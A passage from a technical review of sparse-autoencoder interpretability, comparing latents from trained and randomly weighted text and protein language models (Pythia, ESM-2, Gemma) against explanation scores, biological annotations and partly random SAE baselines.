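Heap and colleagues present the results for all sampled latents as curves, and the curves for the trained and random versions look alike at every model size. For Pythia-6.9B, they also list the scores of 16 individual latents per version, two from each of eight layers. Those lists give the following averages:

| Version | AUC, all 16 latents | AUC, layers 0–12 | AUC, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
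|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, input vectors kept | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise input | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

(The last two columns measure how many different tokens a latent responds to, as explained below.)

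An average over 16 latents has a standard error of about 0.03, so the differences between the first four versions in the first column are too small to distinguish from noise. In the trained model, the average falls from 0.92 in the first half of the network to 0.79 in the second, while in the three random versions it rises slightly. Heap and colleagues' curves for 100 latents per layer also get worse in the trained model's later layers. If anything, the untrained models score higher in the layers where a trained model should have its most sophisticated latents.

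The similarity remained when Heap and colleagues used a second test, called detection, in which Llama judges whole passages instead of marked tokens. It also remained when they trained some SAEs on ten times as much text, repeated the smallest model with five random seeds, and varied the number of latents.

One of these checks used SAEs for Pythia-1B with only 2 latents per embedding dimension and 4 active on each token. These SAEs reconstructed the embeddings much worse than before, yet their latents' explanations scored about as well. A high average explanation score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has captured what is in the model.

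The comparison with noise input is less informative than it looks, because this control gives a token a new random vector at each occurrence. The embedding then contains no trace of the text, so no latent can be correctly explained in terms of words, and any version that keeps track of which token is present would score well above the control. Heap and colleagues stress that the trained and random versions are much closer to each other than to this control, but the relevant evidence is the small difference between those two versions.

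Heap and colleagues also compared trained and random models on standard measures of SAE quality, such as the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, and found similar trends. The exception is the only usual measure that depends on the model's predictions. This measure, which Simon and Zou used for ESM-2, is how much worse the model's predictions become when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the embeddings. A random model predicts badly with or without the replacement, so its result is meaningless and can't serve as a baseline.

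### What the latents respond to

Some latents in untrained models score well because they are active on a single token, so Llama only has to name that token to explain them. In layer 28 of the re-randomised model with learned input vectors, one latent is active on the ampersand and has an AUC of 1.0. In layer 24 of the fully re-randomised model, another is active on the word "vegetables" and has an AUC of 0.96.

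Some latents score well with a wrong explanation. One in layer 12 of a re-randomised model is active on the word "hand", and three of its five listed examples are the phrase "on the other hand". Llama described it as referring to body parts and things held in the hand, and this explanation scored 0.917. The error barely lowers the score because the other tokens marked are rarely words like "foot" or "elbow", which would expose it. A tyrosine detector scores well on phosphotyrosine labels for a similar reason.

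In layer 28 of the trained model, all five examples for one latent are mentions of the company Procter & Gamble, but Llama explained it as fragments of words, and the AUC was 0.713. A human reader would probably find this latent more interesting than the one for ampersands, which scored much higher. The AUC depends on both the latent and how well Llama explains it, and single tokens are the easiest to explain.

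Heap and colleagues measured this difference with token entropy. They took the texts that activate a latent most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t.$$

The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 if 90% falls on one token and 10% on another, and 3.0 if the activation is spread evenly over 20 tokens. The values in the table above are evidently on a compressed scale, since noise latents respond to many different tokens but average only 0.54. These values are therefore useful only for comparison.

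In the trained model, entropy rises from 0.14 in the first half of the network to 0.52 in the second, while in the random versions it stays low throughout. Among the listed latents, 9 of the 16 from the trained model have an entropy above 0.4, compared with none of the 48 from the three random versions. So the trained model's latents depend less on particular tokens in later layers, while the random models' latents remain tied to one or a few.

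High entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful. Latents from the noise-input version have the highest entropy in the early layers and match the trained model's in the later layers. The trained model differs in having latents that respond to many tokens and still have an explanation that works. Six of its 16 listed latents have both an entropy above 0.4 and an AUC above 0.75, including one for funerals and one for house numbers in addresses. None of the 64 latents listed for the other versions meets both conditions. Heap and colleagues' plots of all the sampled latents in several layers show the same pattern.

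Token entropy is a rough measure, and Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. A latent that was active on "hand" only in "on the other hand" would have an entropy of 0, even though its activation would depend on the preceding words. The measure also ignores weaker activations. It is good for detecting when most latents in a collection simply respond to particular words, but less good for ranking latents by how much computation they require.

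### Sparse input that survives a random network

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why a random network's embeddings suit an SAE. The input may already be made of a few items from a large set, a structure that the random network preserves, or the network may create such structure itself.

Text is sparse because each position holds exactly one token out of about 50,000. Giving every token a random vector produces superposition, because it puts 50,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The directions overlap very little. Two random vectors in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Even the nearest of the 50,000 other tokens has a cosine of only about 0.06. A latent that points along the vector for "vegetables", with a cut-off anywhere near 0.5, is therefore active on that token and no other.

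An SAE with 262,144 latents has about five for each token in the vocabulary. The smallest Pythia model has 512 embedding dimensions, which gives its SAE 32,768 latents. That is fewer than the number of tokens, so some latents have to cover several. This fits the finding that AUC rises with model size in every version except noise input. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents become more specific, and therefore easier to explain, as the SAE grows.

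The next question is why the structure survives the network's layers. Suppose that an input vector is

$$\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of properties, nearly all of them close to zero, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

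The result has the same form as before, with the same sparse list $\mathbf{z}$, but the directions are now the columns of $WD$. An SAE can look for these directions as easily as for the old ones. This argument holds whether or not $W$ is learned.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, to which the formula doesn't apply. Heap and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 samples of three sparse properties, compressed them into two dimensions and passed them through a small random network with one nonlinear step. The compressed points formed three arms, one for each property. The arms remained after the points passed through the network, with fewer points between them.

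Pythia's architecture also contributes. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the token's original vector remains part of the sum in every layer. Attention mixes in information from other positions, but a random network hasn't been trained to favor the relevant ones, so this information probably acts more like noise than useful context. That would explain why the latents of the random versions stay tied to single tokens even in layer 28.

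### Sparse structure from the random network itself

To test the second explanation, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known directions in a space of 256 dimensions, with about five active in each sample. As a control, they drew Gaussian noise, which has no such directions, with the same mean and standard deviation. They passed both through a random network with 1,024 hidden units and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs.

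On the sparse inputs, an SAE with enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty recovered the 512 directions almost perfectly. The outputs' true directions are unknown, so Heap and colleagues measured how much variance an SAE could explain at each level of sparsity. Before the data passed through the random network, an SAE needed far less latent activity to explain the same share of variance in the sparse data than in the noise. The network made this difference much smaller by turning the noise into data that an SAE could reconstruct nearly as sparsely as data with real structure.

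They repeated the test with two sets of word vectors learned from text, GloVe (an older set of vectors for single words) and Pythia's input vectors. The GloVe vectors differed less from noise than the artificial sparse data had. As before, passing either the GloVe vectors or their noise control through a random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely.

These results are suggestive, but sparse reconstruction can be easy for other reasons. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, an SAE can explain much of it with a few latents, even when the data are Gaussian noise. Multiplying by random matrices produces a mild version of this because it stretches some directions more than others. Comparing the network's outputs with Gaussian noise that has the same covariance would show whether this uneven variance is enough to explain the results.

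Heap and colleagues leave open which mechanism dominates in Pythia. The survival of the input seems to matter more for the explanation scores. An SAE may easily reconstruct structure that a random network itself created, but a latent for such structure has no reason to correspond to anything in the text. A latent can have a correct explanation only if something in the embedding is tied to particular words. If that something is mostly the token itself, we would expect low token entropy.

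### Experiments in which training made a difference

Other studies have found clear differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that a trained one-layer text model had more interpretable latents than a random one. Their SAEs differ from those of Heap and colleagues in two ways that may matter. Bricken and colleagues' SAEs decomposed the 512 neurons of the model's feedforward block, where a token's vector doesn't pass through unchanged as it does in the residual stream. Their main dictionary also had only 4,096 latents, too few to give each token its own, since vocabularies usually run to tens of thousands of tokens.

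Among the latents listed for Pythia-6.9B, those from the trained model also score higher in the early layers. In layers 0 and 4, the four from the trained model have an average AUC of 0.94, and the twelve from the random versions average 0.81. In layers 24 and 28, the order is reversed, and the trained model's latents average 0.71 while the random ones average 0.91. The samples are very small, but they suggest that a study of one shallow model and a study of many layers could reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

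Board games allow a stricter test. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on language models that had learned to predict the next move in chess and Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, but the moves determine the exact board position, so the researchers could score latents against facts such as "there is a knight on f3". For each fact, they took the best F1 over all latents and thresholds, much as Simon and Zou did for Swiss-Prot concepts. They also measured how well the most precise latents together could reconstruct the whole board.

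By these measures, SAEs on the trained models did much better than SAEs on models with random weights. The game rules make this plausible. In Othello, placing one disc can flip whole lines of the opponent's discs, so the colour of a square depends on the order of many earlier moves. A random network preserves the current move but hasn't been trained to compute its consequences. Its SAE can still score above zero, because a latent for the move "knight to f3" is a fairly good sign that a knight is on f3 at that moment.

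### Raw dimensions with random weights

Nalagatla and colleagues score single embedding dimensions by their signs. They applied this method to randomly initialised versions of three models, and argue that the problem Heap and colleagues found for SAEs doesn't apply to it.

| Model | Best dimension, random weights | Best dimension, trained weights | Threshold from random word sets | Concepts with a score of at least 0.75, random weights |
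|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.646 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.631 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.651 | 11 of 175 |

In two of the models, the average score with random weights is below the level that the best dimension reaches for 5% of random word sets. In Mistral, it is slightly above. Nalagatla and colleagues also searched for concepts without using labels. With random weights, this search found nothing in two models and, in Mistral, a single group that included "widely", "itched", "installed" and "EqualTo". Their main results give higher scores for the same three trained models, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. They also used only one random seed, but neither limitation is likely to overturn the difference.

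The result was almost inevitable if the random weights included the input vectors. "Dog" and "cat" would then have entered the network as unrelated random vectors, and nothing could have brought them together, because the test uses isolated tokens with no context.

The test also does not show that the network's layers learned the concepts. In the trained models, 95% to 100% of the concepts have a dimension in the input vectors that scores at least 0.75 before any layer has acted on them. Training may have put the concepts there and done little more for this task. A better control would keep the learned input vectors and randomise everything else, as one of Heap and colleagues' versions does. If "animal" were still detectable in that model, this would be due to the input vectors rather than the later layers.

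### Explanations written afterwards and labels fixed in advance

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because their tests differ in when the concept is chosen. In fuzzing, Llama writes an explanation based on what activates a latent, so any latent with a consistent pattern can pass, even if the pattern is just the word "vegetables". In the board-game and raw-dimension tests, researchers chose the concepts beforehand, so a latent for "vegetables" gets credit only if that word was one of them.

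Matching latents to biological annotations is one of the tests that fix concepts in advance. An SAE on an untrained protein model can't score well merely because its latents are consistent, since they must also agree with the curators' annotations. The findings on Pythia therefore don't imply that an untrained protein model would match Swiss-Prot as well as a trained one, but they suggest that it might for annotations tied to a single amino acid. The tokens in a protein model are amino acids, so a latent tied to one token could match phosphotyrosine labels but couldn't locate a kinase domain.

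Automatic descriptions of protein latents are closer to fuzzing, so Simon and Zou's test of Claude's descriptions needs a random-weight baseline before it can support a claim about what ESM-2 learned. But the easy way to score well that Heap and colleagues found may not work as well in this test. Claude had to predict a latent's highest activation in each protein, and a latent that detects only lysine would have almost the same highest activation in nearly every protein, because nearly all proteins contain lysine.

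If latents from an untrained text model get the same average explanation score as latents from a trained one, even a high average can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute. But two sets of latents with the same average can still differ in every other way.

The first version of Heap and colleagues' paper suggested that many SAE features probably reflect the statistics of the text and the model's architecture instead of learned computation. The later version states that the results don't imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features. Their data support the change. An untrained model also has an ampersand latent, so training isn't needed to explain that latent. Dismissing the Procter & Gamble latent in the same way would require finding a counterpart in a random model, and none of the 48 latents listed for the random versions closely resembles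 it.

A random-weight control is most useful when researchers apply it concept by concept, with the same labels and the same search for both models. Simon and Zou did this for Swiss-Prot concepts, using a version of ESM-2 whose weights they had shuffled. This control tests only the contribution of the language model's training, because the SAE is still trained on every version of Pythia. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the contribution of the SAE's training by comparing SAEs with random baselines.

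## Does biological annotation matching survive when the model's weights are random?

By InterPLM's count, annotation matching does not survive in ESM-2-8M. Simon and Zou found latents for 143 Swiss-Prot concepts in the trained model and for none in a copy with shuffled weights. But the shuffled copy still had hundreds of latents for single amino acids, and some database labels require little more than detecting a single amino acid.

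### The shuffled-weight control

Simon and Zou randomly shuffled the values within each weight matrix and each set of biases in ESM-2-8M. They ran the same proteins through the shuffled model, trained new SAEs on its embeddings, used the concept scores to choose one SAE per layer, and repeated the test on both halves of the Swiss-Prot sample. No match between a latent and a biological concept scored above 0.5.

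The hundreds of amino acid latents make this result more convincing, because SAEs that had failed to train on the shuffled embeddings would have matched nothing. These SAEs found the information that was present, with F1 scores above 0.5 for individual amino acid types.

Simon and Zou tried 20 combinations of learning rate and sparsity penalty per layer for the real model but only six for the shuffled one. If SAE quality follows a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average about 0.6 standard deviations better than the best of six, which is hardly enough to explain the difference between 143 concepts and none. A larger concern is that they had narrowed the range of settings in early experiments, using measures such as how well ESM-2 predicts amino acids from the reconstruction. That measure is meaningless for a shuffled model, whose embeddings may also differ in size and need a different penalty.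 They also don't mention a second shuffle, so the variation between shuffles is unknown.

A model with no matches can still have latents that score just below the 0.5 threshold. Simon and Zou plot the best score for each concept in both models, but report only the counts in the text. The difference between the two models' scores for each concept is more useful than the counts. If a trained latent scores 0.55 and the shuffled model's best latent scores 0.45, only the trained latent counts as a match, even though most of the agreement did not need training.

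PREreview's reviewers accepted the comparison with the shuffled model as a validation of the features. It is good evidence that the matches depend on training, but much weaker evidence that a latent locates its concept. For example, a latent that is active throughout the enzyme GlmU doesn't distinguish the enzyme's two halves, yet it would probably also disappear in the shuffled model, because recognising GlmU requires training.

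The shuffled model is also a poor substitute for shuffled labels. Units that are active in long runs or throughout a protein family can easily match annotations by chance. The shuffled model's amino acid latents are active at scattered single residues, so they have far fewer opportunities to match this way than the trained model's latents.

### Why residue identity survives and context does not

Shuffling the input matrix gives each amino acid an arbitrary vector of 320 numbers, which is the same wherever that amino acid occurs. If the numbers average about zero, two of these vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so the 20 amino acids remain easy to tell apart. As in Pythia, the amino acid's vector remains part of the sum in every layer.

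What a layer adds to it depends mainly on attention. As a simplification, suppose that a random network spreads its attention evenly over all $L$ residues of a protein. After one attention step, the vector at residue $i$ is

$$\mathbf{h}_i=\mathbf{e}_{a_i}+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}V\mathbf{e}_{a_j}=\mathbf{e}_{a_i}+V\sum_a c_a\,\mathbf{e}_a,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{a_i}$ is the vector of the amino acid at that position, $V$ is a random matrix, and $c_a$ is the share of amino acid $a$ in the protein. The second term is the same at every residue. The embedding therefore contains the residue's own identity and the protein's overall composition, and nothing else.

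If a protein has two lysines, one inside a kinase domain and one outside it, this simplified network gives them identical vectors. The feedforward block processes each residue separately, so the vectors stay identical and no latent can be active at only one of the two lysines. Real attention is never perfectly even, so a random network lets some local context through, but in a protein of 300 residues any one neighbour contributes about 0.3% of the average. Using a latent to represent that context would do little to reduce the squared error that an SAE is trained to minimise.

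Composition could have produced matches. If a family had an unusual mix of amino acids, a latent might have been active throughout its members' sequences and scored well for their domains. The zero count indicates this didn't happen, or at least not often enough to reach 0.5.

Glycine latents in the trained model show the difference between detecting a residue's identity and detecting its context. Three are plain glycine detectors, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. Three others activate on glycines that recur at every third position, as in collagen, the main protein of connective tissue. Simon and Zou gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine and, three positions later, a hidden residue, and raised the latents' values only at the glycine. Raising the plain detectors changed the prediction only at the glycine, while raising the periodic latents also made glycine more likely at the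 hidden position. A shuffled model can easily have plain glycine detectors, but a latent for the repeat needs information from three residues away.

### Twenty tokens instead of fifty thousand

Heap and colleagues' finding on untrained text models carries over only in part. One reason is that curators fixed the Swiss-Prot labels in advance, and another is the size of the vocabulary.

Identifying one of 50,000 equally common tokens gives 15.6 bits of information, while identifying one of 20 amino acids gives 4.3. A latent for the word "vegetables" already identifies a topic, but a latent for lysine is active at about 6% of all residues, in nearly every protein.

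A latent that detects a single amino acid cannot match very rare labels with an F1 above 0.5. Its precision equals the share of that amino acid's residues that carry the label, so even with perfect recall, its F1 exceeds 0.5 only if that share is above one third. The rarest amino acids, tryptophan and cysteine, each make up a little over 1% of residues, so a label must cover at least roughly 0.4% of all residues for any such latent to exceed 0.5. Many InterPLM concepts are far rarer, and the rarest domains might cover only 0.015% of residues.

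For those concepts, a shuffled model that represents little besides amino acids had almost no chance of producing a match, however good the SAE was, so its count of zero matches is close to what we would calculate in advance. The informative cases are the common labels and the labels tied to one amino acid.

The choice of score matters at least as much. A latent in the trained model matched the label 4-aspartylphosphate with an F1 above 0.5. This label marks an aspartate with a phosphate group attached, which bacteria use to pass on signals. Suppose that one protein in a hundred has one such residue, and that aspartate makes up 5.5% of residues in proteins 300 residues long. There are then about 1,650 aspartates for each labelled one, so an aspartate detector has an F1 of about 0.001, although its AUC is about 0.97.

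The zero count in InterPLM does not apply to studies that use the AUC. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* tests only units from trained models. On most of its nine chemical modifications, a shuffled ESM-2 with clean amino acid latents would probably reach an AUC well above 0.9.

### Labels that follow from the amino acid

Disulfide bonds form between cysteines, so nearly every residue with this label is a cysteine. If 40% of the cysteines in a sample carried the label (an illustrative figure), a detector for all cysteines would have a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, and its score would be

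$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot 0.4\cdot 1}{0.4+1}=0.57.$$

That would count as a match in InterPLM, although the detector doesn't distinguish bonded cysteines from free ones. If 30% of cysteines were bonded, it would score 0.46 and fail.

The real share of cysteines with the disulfide bond label in InterPLM's sample was probably below one third. The trained model matched disulfide bonds and the shuffled model did not. If the shuffled model had a latent that cleanly detected cysteine, that latent did not pass, so fewer than a third of cysteines had the label. In that case, the trained latent's score above 0.5 reflects some ability to pick out the bonded ones. This inference fails if the shuffled model had no such latent, which is possible because cysteine is rare.

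Scoring the amino acids directly would remove the uncertainty and require no model. Researchers can treat each of the 20 amino acids as a unit that is on wherever that amino acid occurs, and score these units the same way as the latents. With 433 concepts, that makes 8,660 unit-concept pairs, which a laptop can handle. Some labels need groups of amino acids, such as aspartate and glutamate for regions rich in acidic residues. To build a group, researchers can rank the amino acids by precision on the validation half and add them one at a time until F1 stops rising.

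Domain-adjusted recall helps these simple detectors when labels cover long regions. Suppose that disordered regions contain 25% of all prolines in a sample. A proline detector then has a precision of 0.25, and if it activates in every region, its F1 is 0.40. A latent with an F1 of 0.55 for disorder should be compared with 0.40, not zero.

Removing amino acid identities from the list of concepts doesn't solve the problem, as Hinjos and Urcelay's modification labels showed. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its benchmark of 15 concepts leaves out the 20 amino acid identities but still includes concepts that are partly predictable from identity alone: disulfide bonds, phosphoserine, sugars attached to asparagine, and three labels for regions with an unusual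 mix of amino acids.

Some studies include such a baseline. *Protein embeddings predict binding residues in disordered regions* compares embeddings with a vector of 566 published properties for each amino acid, such as its size or its affinity for water. Because every alanine gets the same 566 numbers, its vector contains no more information than the letter A. The network trained on these vectors uses convolutions, which combine neighbouring residues, so the baseline can also pick up short patterns.

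The same study's random baseline labels 38.8% of disordered residues as binding, matching the share in the training data. Its precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.39. Labelling every residue as binding would give an F1 of 0.56, which is above InterPLM's threshold.

### Motifs, positions and relatives

Many sites follow a pattern of a few residues. For example, cells attach one common type of sugar almost only to an asparagine followed by any amino acid except proline and then by serine or threonine. About 11% of asparagines fit this pattern by chance. Suppose that 4% of asparagines carry the label, all of which fit the pattern. An asparagine detector would then have an F1 of 0.08. A search for the three-residue pattern would have a precision of about 0.35 and an F1 of 0.52, so it would count as a match.

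Longer patterns can be far more precise. In the classic type of zinc finger, two cysteines lie two to four residues apart, followed after 12 residues by two histidines that are three to five residues apart. With typical amino acid frequencies, this pattern occurs by chance about seven times in 7.5 million residues. If the sample contained 200 such zinc fingers and most fitted the pattern, a text search for it could score above 0.9. The zinc-finger latent that Hinjos and Urcelay used for steering scored 0.907, so a text search might equal it for this type of zinc finger. Comparing the latent with those from a random-weight model would not show this.

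When the pattern is not known, researchers can learn it from the labels. A standard method counts how often each amino acid occurs at each position around the labelled sites in the training half, and scores a new site by

$$S=\sum_{j}\log\frac{P_j(a_j)}{q(a_j)},$$

where $P_j(a_j)$ is the frequency of the observed amino acid at position $j$ of the pattern and $q(a_j)$ is its frequency in general. The score is high when the residues are typical of labelled sites and unusual elsewhere.

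*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* uses such scores in the other direction, to predict where a latent is active. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee ran MEME, an established program for finding motifs, on the sequence around each latent's strongest activations. The best motif was a significant predictor for more latents than database labels on residues were in all three layers (69% versus 42% in layer 2, 78% versus 61% in layer 4, and 77% versus 68% in layer 6). They tested both against a null that shuffled residues individually, which is easy to beat.

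Setlur and colleagues also had to separate the effects of sequence and structure, because the data for their shape-based predictions included the local mix of amino acids. They report that the strongest predictions relied mainly on the geometry of the protein chain. A direct test would be to train a predictor on the amino acid mix alone and compare its scores with those of the shape-based predictions.

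Some labels depend mainly on position. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes SAEs for ESM-2-650M that favour latents with similar values at nearby residues. One latent matched 17 short motifs, all at the very end of the protein chain. Its median AUC was 0.97 for the 25 motifs that occur only there, and it had no predictive power for other motifs.

A rule that marks the last 10 residues of every protein would do slightly better than the latent's AUC of 0.97. If a motif occupies the last five residues of a 300-residue protein and is compared with the rest of that protein, the rule's AUC is 0.99. The latent's AUC is therefore not evidence that it carries information beyond position. The evidence that it does is that it was on in 96% of the proteins with a known motif at the end and in only 39% of randomly chosen ones.

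The trained model in that study also has latents like those of a shuffled model. For about 400 of its latents, a single amino acid accounts for more than 99% of activations.

For whole domains, the natural baseline is a search for related proteins. For each test protein, a program such as BLAST finds the most similar protein in the validation half, aligns the two and copies the labels across. PREreview's reviewers suggested BLAST for the missing Nudix label. They also asked whether the proteins that activate one of the enzyme latents are closely related, and whether latents for binding sites change in relatives that have lost the function. The last question suggests a strong test, because a latent for the binding site should switch off in a relative whose site is broken, while one that responds only to the protein family stays on.

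If ESM-2 failed to beat a motif or a search for related proteins, the match would be no evidence of anything more complicated than a short pattern or a family resemblance. The model could still have learned something, because these baselines use the labels and ESM-2 never received them.

### Ways to randomise a model

"Random weights" can refer to several procedures, and they don't remove the same things.

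| Procedure | What remains | What is lost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the values inside each matrix | Every value, including extreme ones | The arrangement of the values | Simon and Zou |
| Fresh initialisation | The architecture and the usual starting scale | Everything training changed, including the size of the weights | Pythia before training |
| Resample with matched mean and variance | The overall size of the weights in each matrix | The arrangement and the extreme values | Heap and colleagues |
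| Resample, but keep the trained input vectors | Also the learned similarities between tokens | What the later layers learned | Heap and colleagues |
| One random vector per token, with no network | The identity of the token | All context | The adenylate kinase study below |

The scale of the weights matters because it affects attention. When the weights are small, attention is nearly even and the simplified network above describes the model well. When they are large, each residue may attend strongly to a few others according to arbitrary rules such as "histidines attend to tryptophans". Its features then carry more context, although most of that context has no biological meaning. A fresh initialisation could therefore give a lower baseline than a shuffle. Shuffling is the better choice if researchers run only one of the two, because it keeps the scale of the trained weights.

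Even shuffling the weights removes more than learned content, because trained matrices often stretch some directions much more than others and shuffling evens this out. Multiplying each matrix by random rotations would keep the amount of stretching exactly and randomise only the directions. If the count were also zero for a model randomised this way, uneven stretching could not explain the trained model's matches.

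Keeping the trained input vectors gives an otherwise random protein model only a little help. In a text model, the vector for "carrot" can already reflect that carrots are vegetables. ESM-2-8M has only 20 vectors for the standard amino acids, or 6,400 numbers, and each amino acid has the same vector wherever it occurs. These vectors can reflect that leucine resembles isoleucine, but they can't identify a kinase domain. This version would therefore test the later layers without giving the random model information about domains. The trained vectors might still help it match labels for groups of similar amino acids, such as acidic regions.

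### Other untrained protein models

Random protein models look much stronger when the task is to predict a measured property. In *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function*, Lu, Lu and Moses (2021) compared three pretrained models with untrained copies on 14 tasks, such as predicting how brightly a variant of a fluorescent protein glows. The largest model, ProtBert, has 420 million weights. In each case, they turned each protein into a single vector and fitted a linear regression to the measured values.

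On six sets of mutation experiments and two tests with the fluorescent protein, the untrained copies did about as well as the pretrained models. On two further fluorescence tests, a simple table of which amino acid occurs at which position beat all the pretrained models. The untrained copy of CPCProt did best among the untrained models, and Lu and colleagues suspect that its convolutions help by combining neighbouring residues.

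They also tested a small random network with different numbers of dimensions. For PETases, enzymes that break down a common plastic, the average rank correlation with measured activity rose from 0.25 with two dimensions to 0.75 with 16 and 0.79 with 2,048. The PETase data came from only 212 proteins. For rhodopsins, which are light-sensitive proteins, the correlation with the colour they absorb rose from −0.23 to 0.16 and 0.47 across the same three sizes.

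These results are compatible with InterPLM's zero because the tasks differ. Many of the proteins in these experiments are variants of one protein that differ in a few amino acids, so a predictor mostly needs amino acid identity. Annotation matching also uses a single latent as it is, while the regression combines all dimensions with weights fitted to the measurements. The regression can therefore use information in a random embedding that no single latent isolates.

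Lu and colleagues warned that in a random model with enough parameters, some parameters may correlate with a given property by chance, and they concluded that claims about pretraining need random baselines. Their warning applies directly to latents.

Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026), in *ProtModernBERT*, let random models learn even more from the labels. They fine-tuned five protein models, including a version of ESM-2 with 150 million weights, starting each from its pretrained weights and from random weights. For disorder, pretraining changed accuracy little but improved the F1 averaged over classes, which gives rare classes equal weight. Pretraining made a large difference to both measures for helices and strands and for a protein's location in the cell.

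This indicates which labels are easy to learn from local sequence, but not what an untrained model contains, because fine-tuning changes the random weights. Disorder is apparently one of the easy labels, which is another reason to be cautious about latents that match it. The gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, because the learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.00005 are typical for adjusting a pretrained model but low for training one from scratch.

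Random embeddings did clearly worse than those of the protein model Ankh in *Leveraging Protein Language Model Embeddings for Catalytic Turnover Prediction of Adenylate Kinase* (2025), which predicts how fast versions of one enzyme from different species work. One baseline gave each amino acid a random vector of 768 numbers, the same length as Ankh's embeddings. Another arranged the vectors so that amino acids that often replace each other in evolution were close together. With the same prediction method, Ankh's embeddings did better than both baselines on every measure. Since neither baseline has a network, the result indicates that Ankh adds useful context but doesn't show whether the benefit comes from its training or its architecture.

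Among these studies, only InterPLM's control scores single latents against annotations, and it uses the smallest ESM-2 model, ESM-2-8M. With the same scoring, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* found better matches in ESM-2-3B than in ESM-2-8M. F1 was higher for the larger model on more than 400 of 476 concepts, by 0.25 on average, and its latents covered 76% of the domain concepts, compared with at most 28% for the smaller model.

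The random baseline might also rise with model size. In text models, Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random versions for the smallest model than for the largest, and Lu and colleagues' random networks improved with more dimensions. A shuffled ESM2-3B still couldn't locate a kinase domain if its attention were nearly even. But weak traces of context could survive in its much larger embedding, so attributing the extra 0.25 to training requires first measuring the shuffled model's score for each concept.

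## Do learned dictionary directions beat random ones?

A random-weight control trains an SAE on the activations of a language model with randomized weights. The opposite control keeps the trained language model and removes some or all of the SAE's training. If a partly random SAE matches as many concepts as an ordinary one, the matches may still reflect what the language model learned, but they don't show that the SAE learned anything.

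In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones on text models. They conclude that the partly random SAEs match the fully trained ones on the standard tests. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because no single baseline matched the fully trained SAEs on every test, and the most successful baseline could still learn a lot.

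### Three partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting either the encoder, which sets when a latent is active, or the decoder, which rebuilds the embedding:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and the encoder learns.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions keep their random starting values, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
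- In the soft-frozen SAE, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

Annotation scores depend only on when a latent is active. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when to activate each latent, so the frozen encoder is the closest of the three to a random dictionary for annotation scoring.

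The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google text model, and SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active on each token. The researchers measured explained variance and ran three other tests. The interpretability test was like the detection test for Pythia, and its score was accuracy on 100 passages. For sparse probing, the researchers picked the latent whose average activation differed most between two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and classified texts with that latent alone. Chance accuracy is 0.5 on both of these tests.

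The causal editing test replaces the values of some latents for a word like "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French.

| SAE (BatchTopK type) | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
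| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 or 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract compares baseline SAEs with fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), probing (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing (0.73 vs. 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen SAE, though the main text gives 0.88 instead of 0.87 for interpretability. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, whose random directions follow the spread of the real embeddings. The soft-frozen SAE scores only 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder scores only 0.55 on editing.

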